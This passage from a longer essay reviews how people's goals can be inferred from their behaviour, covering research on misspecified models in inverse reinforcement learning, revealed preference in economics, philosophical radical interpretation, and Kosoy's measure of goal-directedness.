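An observer who sees someone walk past the gym therefore needs to know more than how the person discounts future rewards. An observer who mistakes a sophisticated person for a resolute one will conclude that the membership isn't worth its price to that person. Skalse and Abate don't try to establish which of the three types describes people best. They also point out that someone whose preferences change over time has no single best policy, so whoever builds the machine has to decide whether exercising or going home counts as the right choice.

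### What a wrong planner costs

Any planner we write down will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. So it matters whether the goals inferred with a nearly correct planner are themselves nearly correct.

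A badly wrong model of how a person plans can lead to absurd conclusions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A machine that attributes every mistake to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

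The observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who passes over a cheaper product because they have no way to judge it on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot treats the person's best available choice as the worst one and updates strongly towards the opposite of their real goal.

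Chan, Critch and Dragan compared an observer who knew each simulated person's kind of irrationality with one who always assumed a Boltzmann planner. Wrongly assuming a Boltzmann planner made the inferred rewards far less accurate than any difference between kinds of irrationality did. For example, someone who looks only a few steps ahead may settle for a small nearby reward because they never notice a larger one further away. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann planner thinks they saw both and concludes that the two rewards are about equal.

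Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors a method can tolerate. An observer who assumes perfect rationality can tolerate none, but one who assumes a Boltzmann planner can be wrong about much more. Suppose a person's real planner gives every action some probability and always makes the best action the most likely one. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann planner will infer a reward function with the right best policies, even if the probabilities they assume are otherwise quite wrong. To get the ranking of all policies right, the observer can be wrong only about β.

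This partly explains why the Boltzmann planner works well for drivers, who usually take the best road they know. But the condition fails for the person on the sofa if the second friend is right, because the person's most common action on weekday evenings would then be a mistake. To apply the theorem, an observer has to assume that people usually do what is best for them, which is what the two friends disagree about.

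The observer also needs the right discount factor and model of where actions lead. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that any error in either can change which policies rank best. At the time, they presumed that a small error would do little harm.

Two years later, Skalse and Abate showed that small errors in the assumptions can lead to large errors in the inferred reward function. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both functions rank all policies the same way. An error in the discount factor or about where actions lead, however small, can put the inferred reward function at a distance of 0.5 from the real one, which they consider very large.

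Potential shaping explains the result about discounting. The extra rewards it adds cancel only at the discount factor that produced them. Any other discount factor leaves a remainder equal to the potential multiplied by the difference between the two factors. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor leaves 0.08 when the potential is 8, but it leaves 8 when the potential is 800, which is more than television is worth.

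But with a potential of 800, the walk to the park would be worth 400, running there −790, and turning back −800. Hardly anyone has preferences like that. The theorem allows them because it covers every possible reward function, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling some out in advance might avoid the problem. It is hard to do this without also ruling out the true reward function.

They also proved that a tiny change in behaviour can turn the inferred goal almost into its opposite. This holds for any planner whose output changes smoothly with the reward function, including the Boltzmann planner. Under that planner, a person who rests on 50.1% of evenings prefers resting by 0.004 / β, and one who rests on 49.9% prefers running by the same amount. When β is 1, choosing the wrong activity barely matters to the person, but when β is 0.001, the difference is 4 and the wrong choice would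 be a serious mistake. A distance that depends only on how the reward functions rank policies is the same in both cases.

### When better models give better answers

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also begin by proving that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed planner can lead to a very large error in the inferred rewards. But the proof uses an invented person who behaves oddly at precisely the actions the observer happened to record, which they think is unlikely in practice.

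Hong and colleagues proved that the expected squared error in the inferred rewards is at most 2/c times the average error in the model of the person. The number c comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that once a person prefers an option, increasing its reward never makes them switch away from it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better shouldn't make them choose vanilla. The researchers found a simple navigation problem where this assumption fails, but many natural biases in their experiments seemed to satisfy it.

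They tested the theorem in three small grid worlds. Each had a goal of unknown value, a nearer stopping point worth 1, and squares of lava that trapped anyone who stepped on them. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others cared too little about later rewards. The error in the inferred value grew steadily with the error in the model, and small errors in the model never led to very large errors in the inferred value.

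They also trained a program to imitate ten people playing a video game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who took them for experts might conclude that they wanted to land where they crashed. The researchers mixed the program with a nearly perfect pilot in different proportions and used each mixture as the assumed planner. The closer the mixture was to the real players, the more accurately the researchers could infer the pad's location.

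These experiments are encouraging, but the observer had very little to find out. In the grid worlds, the only unknown was the value of the goal, and in the game it was the position of the pad. The observer already knew that the players wanted to land on a pad. The researchers had also placed the pads, so they could check their model against how people fly when they want to land in a particular place. Nobody can do the same for a model of how people pursue a career or choose a partner.

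Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases, and that nobody has shown when to expect strong log-concavity. Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the discount factor has only a limited effect, while Skalse and Abate prove that it can be disastrous. Most of this disagreement comes from the assumption of a single best fit, because the disastrous cases rely on potential shaping, which always provides other reward functions that fit equally well. Hong and colleagues' result is the better guide when designers already know almost everything about the goal, as in the landing game, but designers who are trying to learn what someone values in life can't assume that a single reward function fits best.

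### Inferring goals and mistakes together

An observer can also consider several kinds of mistake and use the person's behaviour to infer which is more likely. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for people who give in to temptation or have false beliefs. They were interested in cases like a daily smoker who wishes to quit. A model that treats every lapse as random noise might predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

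Their examples take place on a small map with places to eat. Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café but stops to eat at a doughnut shop on the way. Another doughnut shop was closer to where she started, so she probably hadn't wanted doughnuts all along. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the tempting shop. The program calculates how probable an observed route would be under many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and randomness. From Alice's route, it infers that she either acts very randomly or failed to foresee the temptation. If she failed to foresee it, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, but not by much.

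The program can also account for false beliefs. If the noodle shop near Beth's route is closed, she may have headed there thinking it was open, then settled for the café. To choose between this explanation and temptation, the observer needs to know what Beth believed.

In one test, a character ate doughnuts on two outings and went to the café on one. The program put the probability that the character preferred the café at 0.59, because the route to the café looked like an effort to avoid temptation. A version of the program that did not model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same outings to 50 people, and 54% said the character preferred the café.

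That agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the 54% had a margin of error of 7 points and is compatible with an even split. The characters were also invented, so the program's conclusion could be checked only against other people's guesses, not against a true preference. The program could reach that conclusion only because Evans and colleagues had given it a short list of possible mistakes. The possibilities it was given did not include a character who hates every meal they choose. Its probability for the café rose further when they made random behaviour less likely in advance.

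*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a different kind of mistake. It assumes that people plan only a little way ahead, act on that plan, and then plan again. In one puzzle, a player uses their only key on a door that brings them closer to a blue gem, and then gets stuck because they didn't collect two other keys first. The program still infers that the player wanted the blue gem, because a short-sighted search for it would lead to this failure. Across a range of puzzles, the program inferred goals more accurately than a standard method of inverse reinforcement learning. It was given a list of possible goals and assumed that every player was trying to reach one of them.

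Shah and colleagues tried to do without a list of mistakes by training a neural network to act as the planner, so that it could learn any systematic bias from examples. Twelve kinds of simulated people moved around random 14 × 14 grids, each with seven reward squares. The six basic types were optimal, naive about temptation, sophisticated about temptation, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident, and each also had a noisier version.

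The researchers compared several ways of inferring the rewards from 8,000 examples of behaviour. They scored each method by the share of the possible reward a machine would earn if it planned perfectly using the inferred rewards. They also tested how well each method predicted a person's moves on new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

| Method | Reward earned, average of all twelve | Reward earned, naive person | Moves predicted, naive person |
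|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal behaviour | 67.0% | 86.4% | 60.1% |
| Assume a Boltzmann planner | 79.7% | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| Learn the planner from grids with known rewards | 89.5% | 91.1% | 58.6% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 87.5% | 61.8% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 71.1% |

The method that learned everything from scratch predicted people best but was useless for helping them. It earned 2.6% for all twelve kinds of person, which suggests that the rewards it inferred contained almost no information about what any of them wanted. This is the clearest experimental evidence that better prediction doesn't by itself reveal people's goals.

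All the learning methods assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar grids. That assumption isn't enough to identify the person's rewards, because a person who seeks rewards and a person who avoids the opposite rewards behave identically on every grid. One successful method also started from an optimal planner, which amounts to assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want. The other successful method received the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 examples and had to infer only the remaining 1,000.

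Learning the planner also had a practical drawback, because the neural network could only approximate good planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed nearly optimal behaviour, the machine earned 98.1% for the optimal person and 96.1% for the naive one. It earned only 8.7% for the noisy version of the optimal person, so its success depended heavily on the assumption being right. The grids also made the task easier. Shah and colleagues suggest that if a person eventually reaches the best square, assuming optimal behaviour is enough to identify it, and a machine can then do nearly as well as possible by going there and staying.

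In a simulation, researchers can write down the true rewards for 7,000 grids. To do the same for a real person, they would have to know what that person wanted on thousands of occasions, including when the person did something other than what they wanted.

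## How economists and philosophers face the same gap

Economists judge whether taxes and subsidies leave people better off, although nobody can tell them what those people truly want. They have traditionally handled this by assuming that people choose what is best for themselves. Philosophers have worked on a harder version of the problem, in which an observer has to work out what a stranger believes and means as well as what they want.

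### Reading preferences from choices

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of *revealed preference* in 1938. A shopper who buys apples when pears cost the same reveals a preference for apples, as long as they don't buy pears on another day when nothing relevant has changed. Hendrik Houthakker extended this consistency requirement to longer chains of choices in 1950. Thoma (2026) explains in *The precision fallacy* that economists can describe someone's choices with a single ranking of the options if those choices are stable, consistent and unaffected by irrelevant circumstances.

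Someone's choices can fail this consistency test, but passing it doesn't show that they prefer what they choose. A shopper who always bought the fruit they liked least would be just as consistent as one who always bought their favourite. To infer preferences from purchases, economists have to assume in advance that people pick what they like best, which means assuming that the planner is rational.

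Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, show that even a perfectly rational person's choices may not reveal what would make them best off. In their most extreme example, a person always chooses cake over a painful early death but would be happiest if death were the only option, because their well-being depends partly on what they could have chosen. Letting them choose between keeping both options and having only death would not reveal this. They would keep both, since they want to have no way of avoiding death and the offer itself gives them one.

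Common sense is enough to dismiss that possibility, but not others like it. Some people always share with others when they can, and they would make the same choices whether they enjoyed giving or gave only because they would feel guilty otherwise. If they enjoy giving, the opportunity makes them better off, but if they give only to avoid guilt, they would be happier if nobody asked.

Kőszegi and Rabin's general result is that any behaviour, combined with any claim about which circumstances are good for people, is consistent with perfect rationality. Their theorem is about as simple as the one Armstrong and Mindermann later proved, but Kőszegi and Rabin keep the person rational and vary how much each set of options is worth to them, rather than varying the planner.

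### Finding a preference through a mistake

Kőszegi and Rabin are more hopeful about what economists can learn once they make some assumptions. In one of their examples, a woman chooses between two bets on a coin. One pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, and the other $85 for heads and $120 for tails. With no earlier flips, she takes the $120/$90 bet, which pays more on average. After three heads in a row, she takes the $85/$120 bet. After three tails, she likewise favours heads. She seems to believe that a coin is "due" to change sides, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy.

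The mistake helps reveal her preference. After three heads, she can choose between two bets. The first gives her four apples for heads and four oranges for tails. The second gives her five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. She takes the first, even though it gives her less fruit. Since she expects tails, she is choosing four oranges over five apples, so she must like oranges more. An observer who assumed she knew the true odds would struggle to explain why she gave up a piece of fruit.

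This reasoning assumes that how much she likes money doesn't depend on the coin. Without that assumption, she may simply enjoy betting on tails after a run of heads, which would not be a mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that economists can always invent a taste like this to make behaviour look rational. They prefer the gambler's fallacy as an explanation because it gives general guidance in advance, whereas the invented taste has to be fitted to her choices afterwards. That is a good reason for an economist who needs to predict new bets, but a perfect predictor already knows how she will bet, so it would need another reason to prefer the explanation that includes a mistake.

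Other cases are less clear. Some people move to a wealthier neighbourhood and become less happy because they now compare themselves with richer neighbours. They may have failed to foresee this, or they may have foreseen it and moved anyway because they would have hated to stay where they were just to avoid feeling envious.

### Deciding which choices to ignore

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to respect people's choices without assuming those choices are consistent. They count option x as better than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Where choices conflict, they accept that there may be no answer. They think choices deserve respect in their own right, so they don't claim to uncover the person's underlying goals.

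Their rule depends on what counts as the same option. If resting on a weekday evening and resting on a weekend morning are different options, the person on the sofa never contradicts themselves, and everything they do is acceptable under the rule. If the time is only a circumstance of the choice, their choices conflict and the rule can't rank running against resting. Bernheim and Rangel call such circumstances *ancillary conditions*, and they expect analysts to differ on what counts as one.

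To settle more cases, they propose discarding choices that people make under suspect conditions. American visitors to Britain, for example, often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. Suppose one visitor steps out in front of a car on Monday, but sees a car and waits on Tuesday. The visitor seems to want to avoid cars if we discard Monday's choice, but to step in front of them if we discard Tuesday's.

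The record of choices doesn't show which one to discard. Bernheim and Rangel would discard Monday's choice because the visitor wasn't paying attention to the traffic. They would use evidence from psychology and neuroscience to identify such lapses, which might well establish that the visitor never noticed the car. But we need a further assumption to conclude that the choice shouldn't count. Almost everyone would accept that assumption for pedestrians, which is why the example is so persuasive.

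Attention helps less when the person knows all the relevant facts both times. Suppose the person on the sofa would choose on Sunday to run on Tuesday evening, but then choose to rest when Tuesday evening comes. Some people would trust Sunday's choice, because the person makes it away from temptation. Others would trust Tuesday's, because they think people can properly appreciate a reward only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel conclude, "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy." Asking the person which choice to follow doesn't resolve it either, because they have to answer at a particular time, and if they answer on Sunday, they are again choosing from a distance.

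### Whether there is a rational person inside

Many economists hope to correct for a person's mistakes and reconstruct what that person would have chosen with perfect reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that such a choice always exists. They think this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists then attribute mistakes to the shell but never explain how the agent inside forms its preferences.

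In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, whereas students who chose between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, so the difference seems irrational. But the difference doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They compare him with an imaginary SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much Joe would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. But these facts may not determine which is better overall, and SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whichever is at the front. Infante and colleagues can't find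 any principle of good reasoning that he would break by taking it. If they are right, removing all of Joe's mistakes would not produce a stable preference.

They accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. When two companies supply identical electricity, it is reasonable to say that a customer who buys from the more expensive one has made a mistake. Everyone can agree to rank the two suppliers by price, but there is no such agreed ranking for cake and fruit.

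Thoma thinks economists can manage without the inner agent. They can look for the preferences that people ought to have, given what they care about, even if nobody has those preferences yet. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, also argues that a suitable notion of rationality makes the inner agent unnecessary. But Thoma finds that the search for these preferences can fail for another reason, which she illustrates with three flats:

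| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

Someone choosing a flat might prefer D to C, E to D, and C to E, each time because two advantages outweigh one disadvantage. These preferences form a circle, so a rational person would have to change at least one. Changing any one of them breaks the circle, but each change makes a different flat the best. If nothing else the person cares about favours one change over the others, there is no fact about which flat they ought to prefer until they make up their mind. Thoma points out that Bernheim and Rangel avoid this difficulty because their method can leave options unranked.

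### Interpreting a stranger

Philosophers call their version of the problem *radical interpretation*. In 1960, W. V. Quine described an early form of it, in which a linguist tries to translate an unknown language. Donald Davidson developed the problem further. Lewis (1974) in *Radical Interpretation* and Dennett (1981) in *True Believers* also ask how an observer can work out what someone wants.

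| Philosopher | What the interpreter starts with | What the interpreter has to find | How the interpreter chooses an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quine | The sentences speakers would accept or reject in each situation | A translation | Fit the responses, and avoid translations that make speakers say obviously false things |
| Davidson | The sentences a speaker holds true | What the sentences mean and what the speaker believes | Treat the speaker as mostly right |
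| Lewis | All the physical facts about a person | The person's beliefs, desires and meanings | Treat the person as rational and broadly like ourselves, and follow four rules about language |
| Dennett | A system's situation, purpose and behaviour | Its beliefs and desires | Attribute the ones it ought to have, then check the predictions |

Quine imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "rabbit parts", which are present whenever a rabbit is, if the rest of the translation is changed to fit. Quine argued that conflicting translations could fit everything speakers are disposed to say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he concluded that there is no single correct way to determine what people mean and believe. Quine's linguist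 is in much the same position as a perfect predictor, since complete knowledge of how people would speak doesn't settle what they mean.

Davidson relied more heavily on the *principle of charity*, the rule that interpreters should treat people as mostly rational and mostly right. Suppose a stranger says the same word whenever it rains. The word may mean "rain" and the stranger may be right every time, or it may mean "sunshine" and the stranger may be wrong every time. An interpreter who follows the principle would choose "rain". Without a rule like this, an interpreter could give the word any meaning by attributing a strange enough belief to the speaker.

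Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles in his brain. The interpreter knows far more than Karl's policy, but still needs principles to get from the physical facts to his beliefs and desires. One principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another is Lewis's refined version of charity, in which the interpreter assumes that Karl shares our basic values and ways of learning, then works out what he would believe and want given his own experience. This holds only approximately, because Karl's upbringing may, for example, have taught him to like raw eel.

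These principles serve as a normative assumption. Treating Karl as rational restricts which planners we can attribute to him, and treating him as similar to us restricts which reward functions we can attribute to him. Lewis anticipates the complaint that the interpreter is relying on mere opinion about what people should want, and asks, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" His deeper defence is that these principles are part of what "belief" and "desire" mean. On this view, anyone who says that Karl hates everything he chooses is no longer talking about desire in the ordinary sense.

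That is a good answer to the anti-greedy pair, but it doesn't settle the dispute about the person on the sofa. Both friends use "want" in its ordinary sense. The friend who exercises every evening might think the most charitable interpretation is that the person wants to run, while the other might think it is that the person wants to rest.

Lewis's demand that behaviour make sense also seems to support the friend who thinks the person likes resting. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, allows for more mistakes by interpreting people as members of a kind. A faulty pocket calculator can still have a number stored in its memory, even if the fault stops it from having its usual effects, because of what the same internal state does in other calculators of that model. Similarly, the person on the sofa might be in a state that makes most people go running. That state could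 count as a desire to run, even if it never gets this person off the sofa on a weekday. But someone has to decide which kind the person belongs to, and Lewis accepts that different choices may give different answers.

Dennett's *intentional stance* treats something as a rational agent. The interpreter works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. Dennett admits that this works too easily in some cases. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly as a rational agent would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He dismisses this case because we already knew the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

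The greedy pair has the same fault. But a perfect predictor that applied this test would also have to reject the sensible accounts of a person's goals, since none of them would improve its predictions.

Dennett imagines Martians who predict everything people do from physics alone, without thinking of anyone as having beliefs or desires. A woman answers the telephone and asks the caller to pick up wine on the way home because the boss is coming to dinner. A human listener can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martians can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near collision on the way. Dennett argues that the Martians miss a real pattern, because countless different movements would lead to the same outcome as long as the people had the same beliefs and desires.

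The example gives us a strong reason to think that beliefs and desires are more than a convenient fiction, but it helps less in telling a desire from a mistake. "Tired people stay at home" and "this person prefers to rest after work" describe the same pattern in the person's evenings.

### How beliefs and desires trade off

All these interpreters have to infer beliefs and desires together, and they can explain the same behaviour by changing one to offset a change in the other. The person on the sofa might rest after work because they don't care about fitness, or they might care about it a great deal but believe that evening exercise will ruin their sleep. Similarly, the bets of Kőszegi and Rabin's gambler could come from a false belief about coins or an unusual liking for tails.

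Davidson and Lewis both hoped that decision theory could separate a person's beliefs from their values. Both used Richard Jeffrey's version, in which a person's preferences between possible pieces of news are supposed to reveal how likely and how desirable the person thinks each piece is. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that these preferences determine only the product of probability and value. The table describes two employees waiting to hear about their jobs.

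| News | Ambitious pessimist | Anxious optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 20% likely, worth 5 | 40% likely, worth 2.5 |
| No change | 40% likely, worth 0 | 40% likely, worth 0 |
| Dismissal | 40% likely, worth −2.5 | 20% likely, worth −5 |

For both employees, multiplying each outcome's probability by its value gives 1 for promotion, 0 for no change and −1 for dismissal. News that rules out only dismissal is worth 1/0.6, or about 1.7, to the pessimist and 1/0.8, or 1.25, to the optimist. Both would like it less than news of a promotion and more than news of no change. They also rank every other combination in the same order, so their preferences don't show which one is the pessimist.

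An adviser who wants to help would need to know whether the person is the pessimist or the optimist. Suppose the adviser can either add ten percentage points to the chance of promotion or take ten points off the chance of dismissal, with the chance of "no change" making up the difference. For the pessimist, helping with the promotion is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and preventing dismissal is worth 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. For the optimist, helping with the promotion is worth 0.25 and preventing dismissal is worth 0.5.

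An economist might try to tell the employees apart by offering each a choice between $10 if they are promoted and $10 if they are dismissed. Someone who thinks dismissal more likely should take the second offer, but so might someone who thinks it less likely and would need the money more without a job. The test works only if $10 is worth the same to them in both cases, which is the kind of assumption Kőszegi and Rabin made about money and coins.

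Hattiangadi and Stefánsson looked for a decision theory that would do better and found that each one they considered has at least one of three faults. It may fail to determine a person's beliefs, as Jeffrey's does. It may set conditions that real people don't meet, such as there always being something they would like even more. Or it may require the interpreter to know preferences that nobody could work out from the physical facts.

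### Ignorance or no fact to know

If several interpretations survive every test, perhaps one of them is right and we don't know which, or perhaps there is nothing more to know. Quine thought there was no fact about which translation was correct. Davidson also accepted a good deal of indeterminacy, but considered it as harmless as the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. That comparison fails for the two employees because the adviser would help each of them differently, while changing the temperature scale doesn't change what anyone should do.

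Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that people really have particular beliefs. In their example, Karla wants a successful career. Her preferences don't show whether she thinks success together with snow in London is more or less likely than success together with snow in Copenhagen. If she does consider one more likely and an interpreter can't tell which, the interpreter has failed to discover a fact about her.

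Lewis's position lies between these views. He accepts that some desires are indeterminate, such as those of a compulsive thief, where no interpretation satisfies every principle and several come about equally close. But he holds, as what he calls a credo and without offering proof, that two conflicting interpretations could not both fit perfectly. If someone proved that the known principles allowed two such interpretations, he would conclude that some principle was still missing.

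Dennett thinks that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe or want. Two interpretations might then predict someone's behaviour about equally well, and better than any others. He doesn't conclude that every interpretation is acceptable, because how well each one works is still an objective matter. He also thinks the possibility of radically different but equally good interpretations of a human being is negligible in practice. That is plausible if interpreters start, as he recommends, with the beliefs and desires a person ought to have, but the degenerate pairs show how much depends on that starting point.

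A person can have settled preferences about some things and not others. Joe may have no settled preference about dessert but still have a definite preference for staying alive.

### Predicting people and helping them

Dennett recommends the intentional stance as a way to predict what people will do. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong contrasts this with a stance we take to find out what people want, so that we can help them get it. Treating people as fully rational can work for prediction but not for this second purpose, because it assumes they make no mistakes that we could help them avoid.

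In everyday life the two purposes seem to go together, since we predict our friends better when we understand what they want. Armstrong attributes this to people's built-in understanding of other minds, which he calls an "empathy machine". People use their sense of their own goals to predict others, so sensible accounts of human goals feel simple to them. Similarly, an angry god once seemed a simple explanation of thunder, although a god with human emotions is far more complicated than electromagnetism.

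Armstrong holds that preferences are an interpretation and not a fact about a person. A commenter disagreed, saying that anyone who thought the commenter didn't prefer a happy, meaningful life to pure agony would be factually wrong. The commenter compared preferences to temperature, since hotter things would still be hotter even if we invented a scale that gave them lower numbers. Armstrong replied that an outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in people, but people can partly define their own through empathy and reflection.

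The comparison with temperature fairly answers the claim that preferences must be subjective because many reward functions can describe them. But the commenter's evidence for a definite preference is the experience of liking some things more than others, and a perfect predictor has access to that experience only through what people would say and do.

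## Assuming that people are good at getting what they want

Davidson and Lewis wanted interpreters to treat people as broadly rational, but neither quantified this. Several AI researchers have since tried to, reasoning that people are usually better at getting what they want than at getting things they don't care about. An observer who knows someone's whole policy should therefore look for the goal it serves unusually well. A person who wins nearly every game of chess almost certainly wants to win, because hardly anyone could win that often while pursuing a different goal.

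### Planners that do well on random goals

A commenter on Armstrong's blog post *Reward learning summary* suggested scoring each planner by the average reward it would earn if it had to pursue reward functions drawn at random. Planners with higher scores would start out more probable. The commenter called this an "evolutionary prior", because planners that usually achieve their goals seem more likely to exist, and thought Armstrong and Mindermann's result would not hold under it.

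In the toy case, a random reward function gives each action a 0 or a 1. The greedy planner gets 1 unless both actions are worth 0, so it averages 0.75. The anti-greedy planner gets 1 only if both are worth 1, so it averages 0.25. The indifferent planner ignores the rewards and averages 0.5. The tired planner ignores them on weekday evenings and is greedy at weekends, so it averages 0.625. The prior therefore counts against two of the three degenerate pairs but favours the third, in which the person wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake.

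Suppose a planner's probability grows exponentially with its score, at a rate λ. In the toy case, a planner is just a list of sixteen policies, one for each reward function, and its score is the average of the sixteen rewards they earn. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the prior treats the sixteen entries as independent. Averaging over all planners then gives

P(π | R) ∝ e^(λV(π, R)/16).

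This is the formula for a Boltzmann planner with β = λ/16. An observer who adopts the evolutionary prior here ends up with the same beliefs about the person's goals as one who assumes a Boltzmann planner. The table shows some of those beliefs after the observer has learned the policy.

| β | Wants exactly what they do | Wants to run in both situations | Wants nothing | Wants the opposite of what they do |
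|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 2.6% | 6.25% | 0.4% |
| Very large | 25% | 0% | 6.25% | 0% |

The commenter was right that behaviour now changes the probabilities. But the second friend's opinion becomes less probable as the observer assumes more competence, and the probability that the person wants nothing never changes.

The evolutionary argument for the prior is also weaker than it looks. Natural selection favoured ancestors who were good at finding food, avoiding danger and raising children, rather than at maximising random reward functions. A planner could be very good at those tasks and poor at most others.

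### Kosoy's measure

Kosoy's approach doesn't ask how a person would pursue goals they don't have. It compares what the person actually does with what random policies would do. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Alexander Appel define how intelligently an agent pursues a given goal. They use losses, but the definition is easier to follow with a utility function U, which plays the same part as a reward function:

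g(π | U) = −log₂ Pr[V(π′, U) ≥ V(π, U)].

Here π′ is a policy drawn at random from some baseline distribution. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the person, g is 10 bits.

This number can't identify a goal by itself, because nothing beats the goal of doing exactly what the person does. Kosoy deals with this in *The learning-theoretic agenda status 2023* by subtracting a penalty for complicated goals. One version of the full measure is

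g′(π) = the highest value, over all U and M, of log₂(1 / Pr[V(π′, U) ≥ V(π, U)]) − K(U, M).

M is a programming language that fixes the person's beliefs by determining which possible worlds count as simple and therefore probable. If the observer already knows those beliefs, the inferred goal is the U with the highest score g(π | U) − K(U). Kosoy slightly prefers a similar formula that replaces g(π | U) with the description length of the simplest policy that does at least as well as π. She leaves open whether the two formulas always give nearly the same answer.

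In the toy case, with all four policies equally likely, the first term comes out as follows.

| Goal | Policies that do at least as well | g in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Doing exactly what the person does | 1 of 4 | 2 |
| Running in both situations | 3 of 4 | 0.42 |
| Resting in both situations | 3 of 4 | 0.42 |
| Nothing | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| The opposite of what the person does | 4 of 4 | 0 |

The second friend's goal, "running", is shorter than "resting on weekday evenings and running on weekend mornings", and with the penalty it scores higher if the difference is more than log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The measure can therefore favour an explanation in which someone makes mistakes. But the reverse goal, resting in both situations, scores as well as running in both, because the person runs half the time and so is no better at one than at the other.

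### When the intended goal wins

Real policies are long, and for them the choice of baseline matters a great deal. Suppose a policy covers a million yes-or-no decisions but takes only 1,000 bits to describe. If random policies toss a coin for each decision, the chance of matching the person is 2^(−1,000,000), and the goal of doing exactly what they do scores about 999,000 bits. If simpler policies are more likely, the chance is about 2^(−1,000), and the same goal scores about 0. Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior as the baseline, which leads to these approximate scores:

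| Goal | g(π given U) | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent pair: nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy pair: exactly what the person does | K(π) | K(π) | 0 |
| Anti-greedy pair: the opposite | 0 | K(π) | −K(π) |
| Intended goal U\* | g(π given U\*) | K(U\*) | g(π given U\*) − K(U\*) |
| Intended goal reversed, for a competent person | 0 | K(U\*) | −K(U\*) |

The intended goal beats all three degenerate pairs if g(π | U\*) > K(U\*), give or take a few bits. For a goal that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this means that fewer than one in 2^1,000 random policies does as well as the person. The person's own policy is always one of the policies that do as well, so g can't be much more than K(π). The intended goal must therefore have a shorter description than the policy, and the person must be good at pursuing it.

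Reversal is no longer a serious problem for a competent person, because almost every random policy beats them at the reversed goal.

Kosoy's measure also avoids Armstrong's argument about zipped files, because its penalty applies only to the goal. The person's biases count against the intended goal only by making the person less successful, no matter how many bits it would take to describe them.

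But the intended goal also has to beat rivals that turn a mistake into a preference. It beats another goal U only if

K(U) − K(U\*) > g(π | U) − g(π | U\*).

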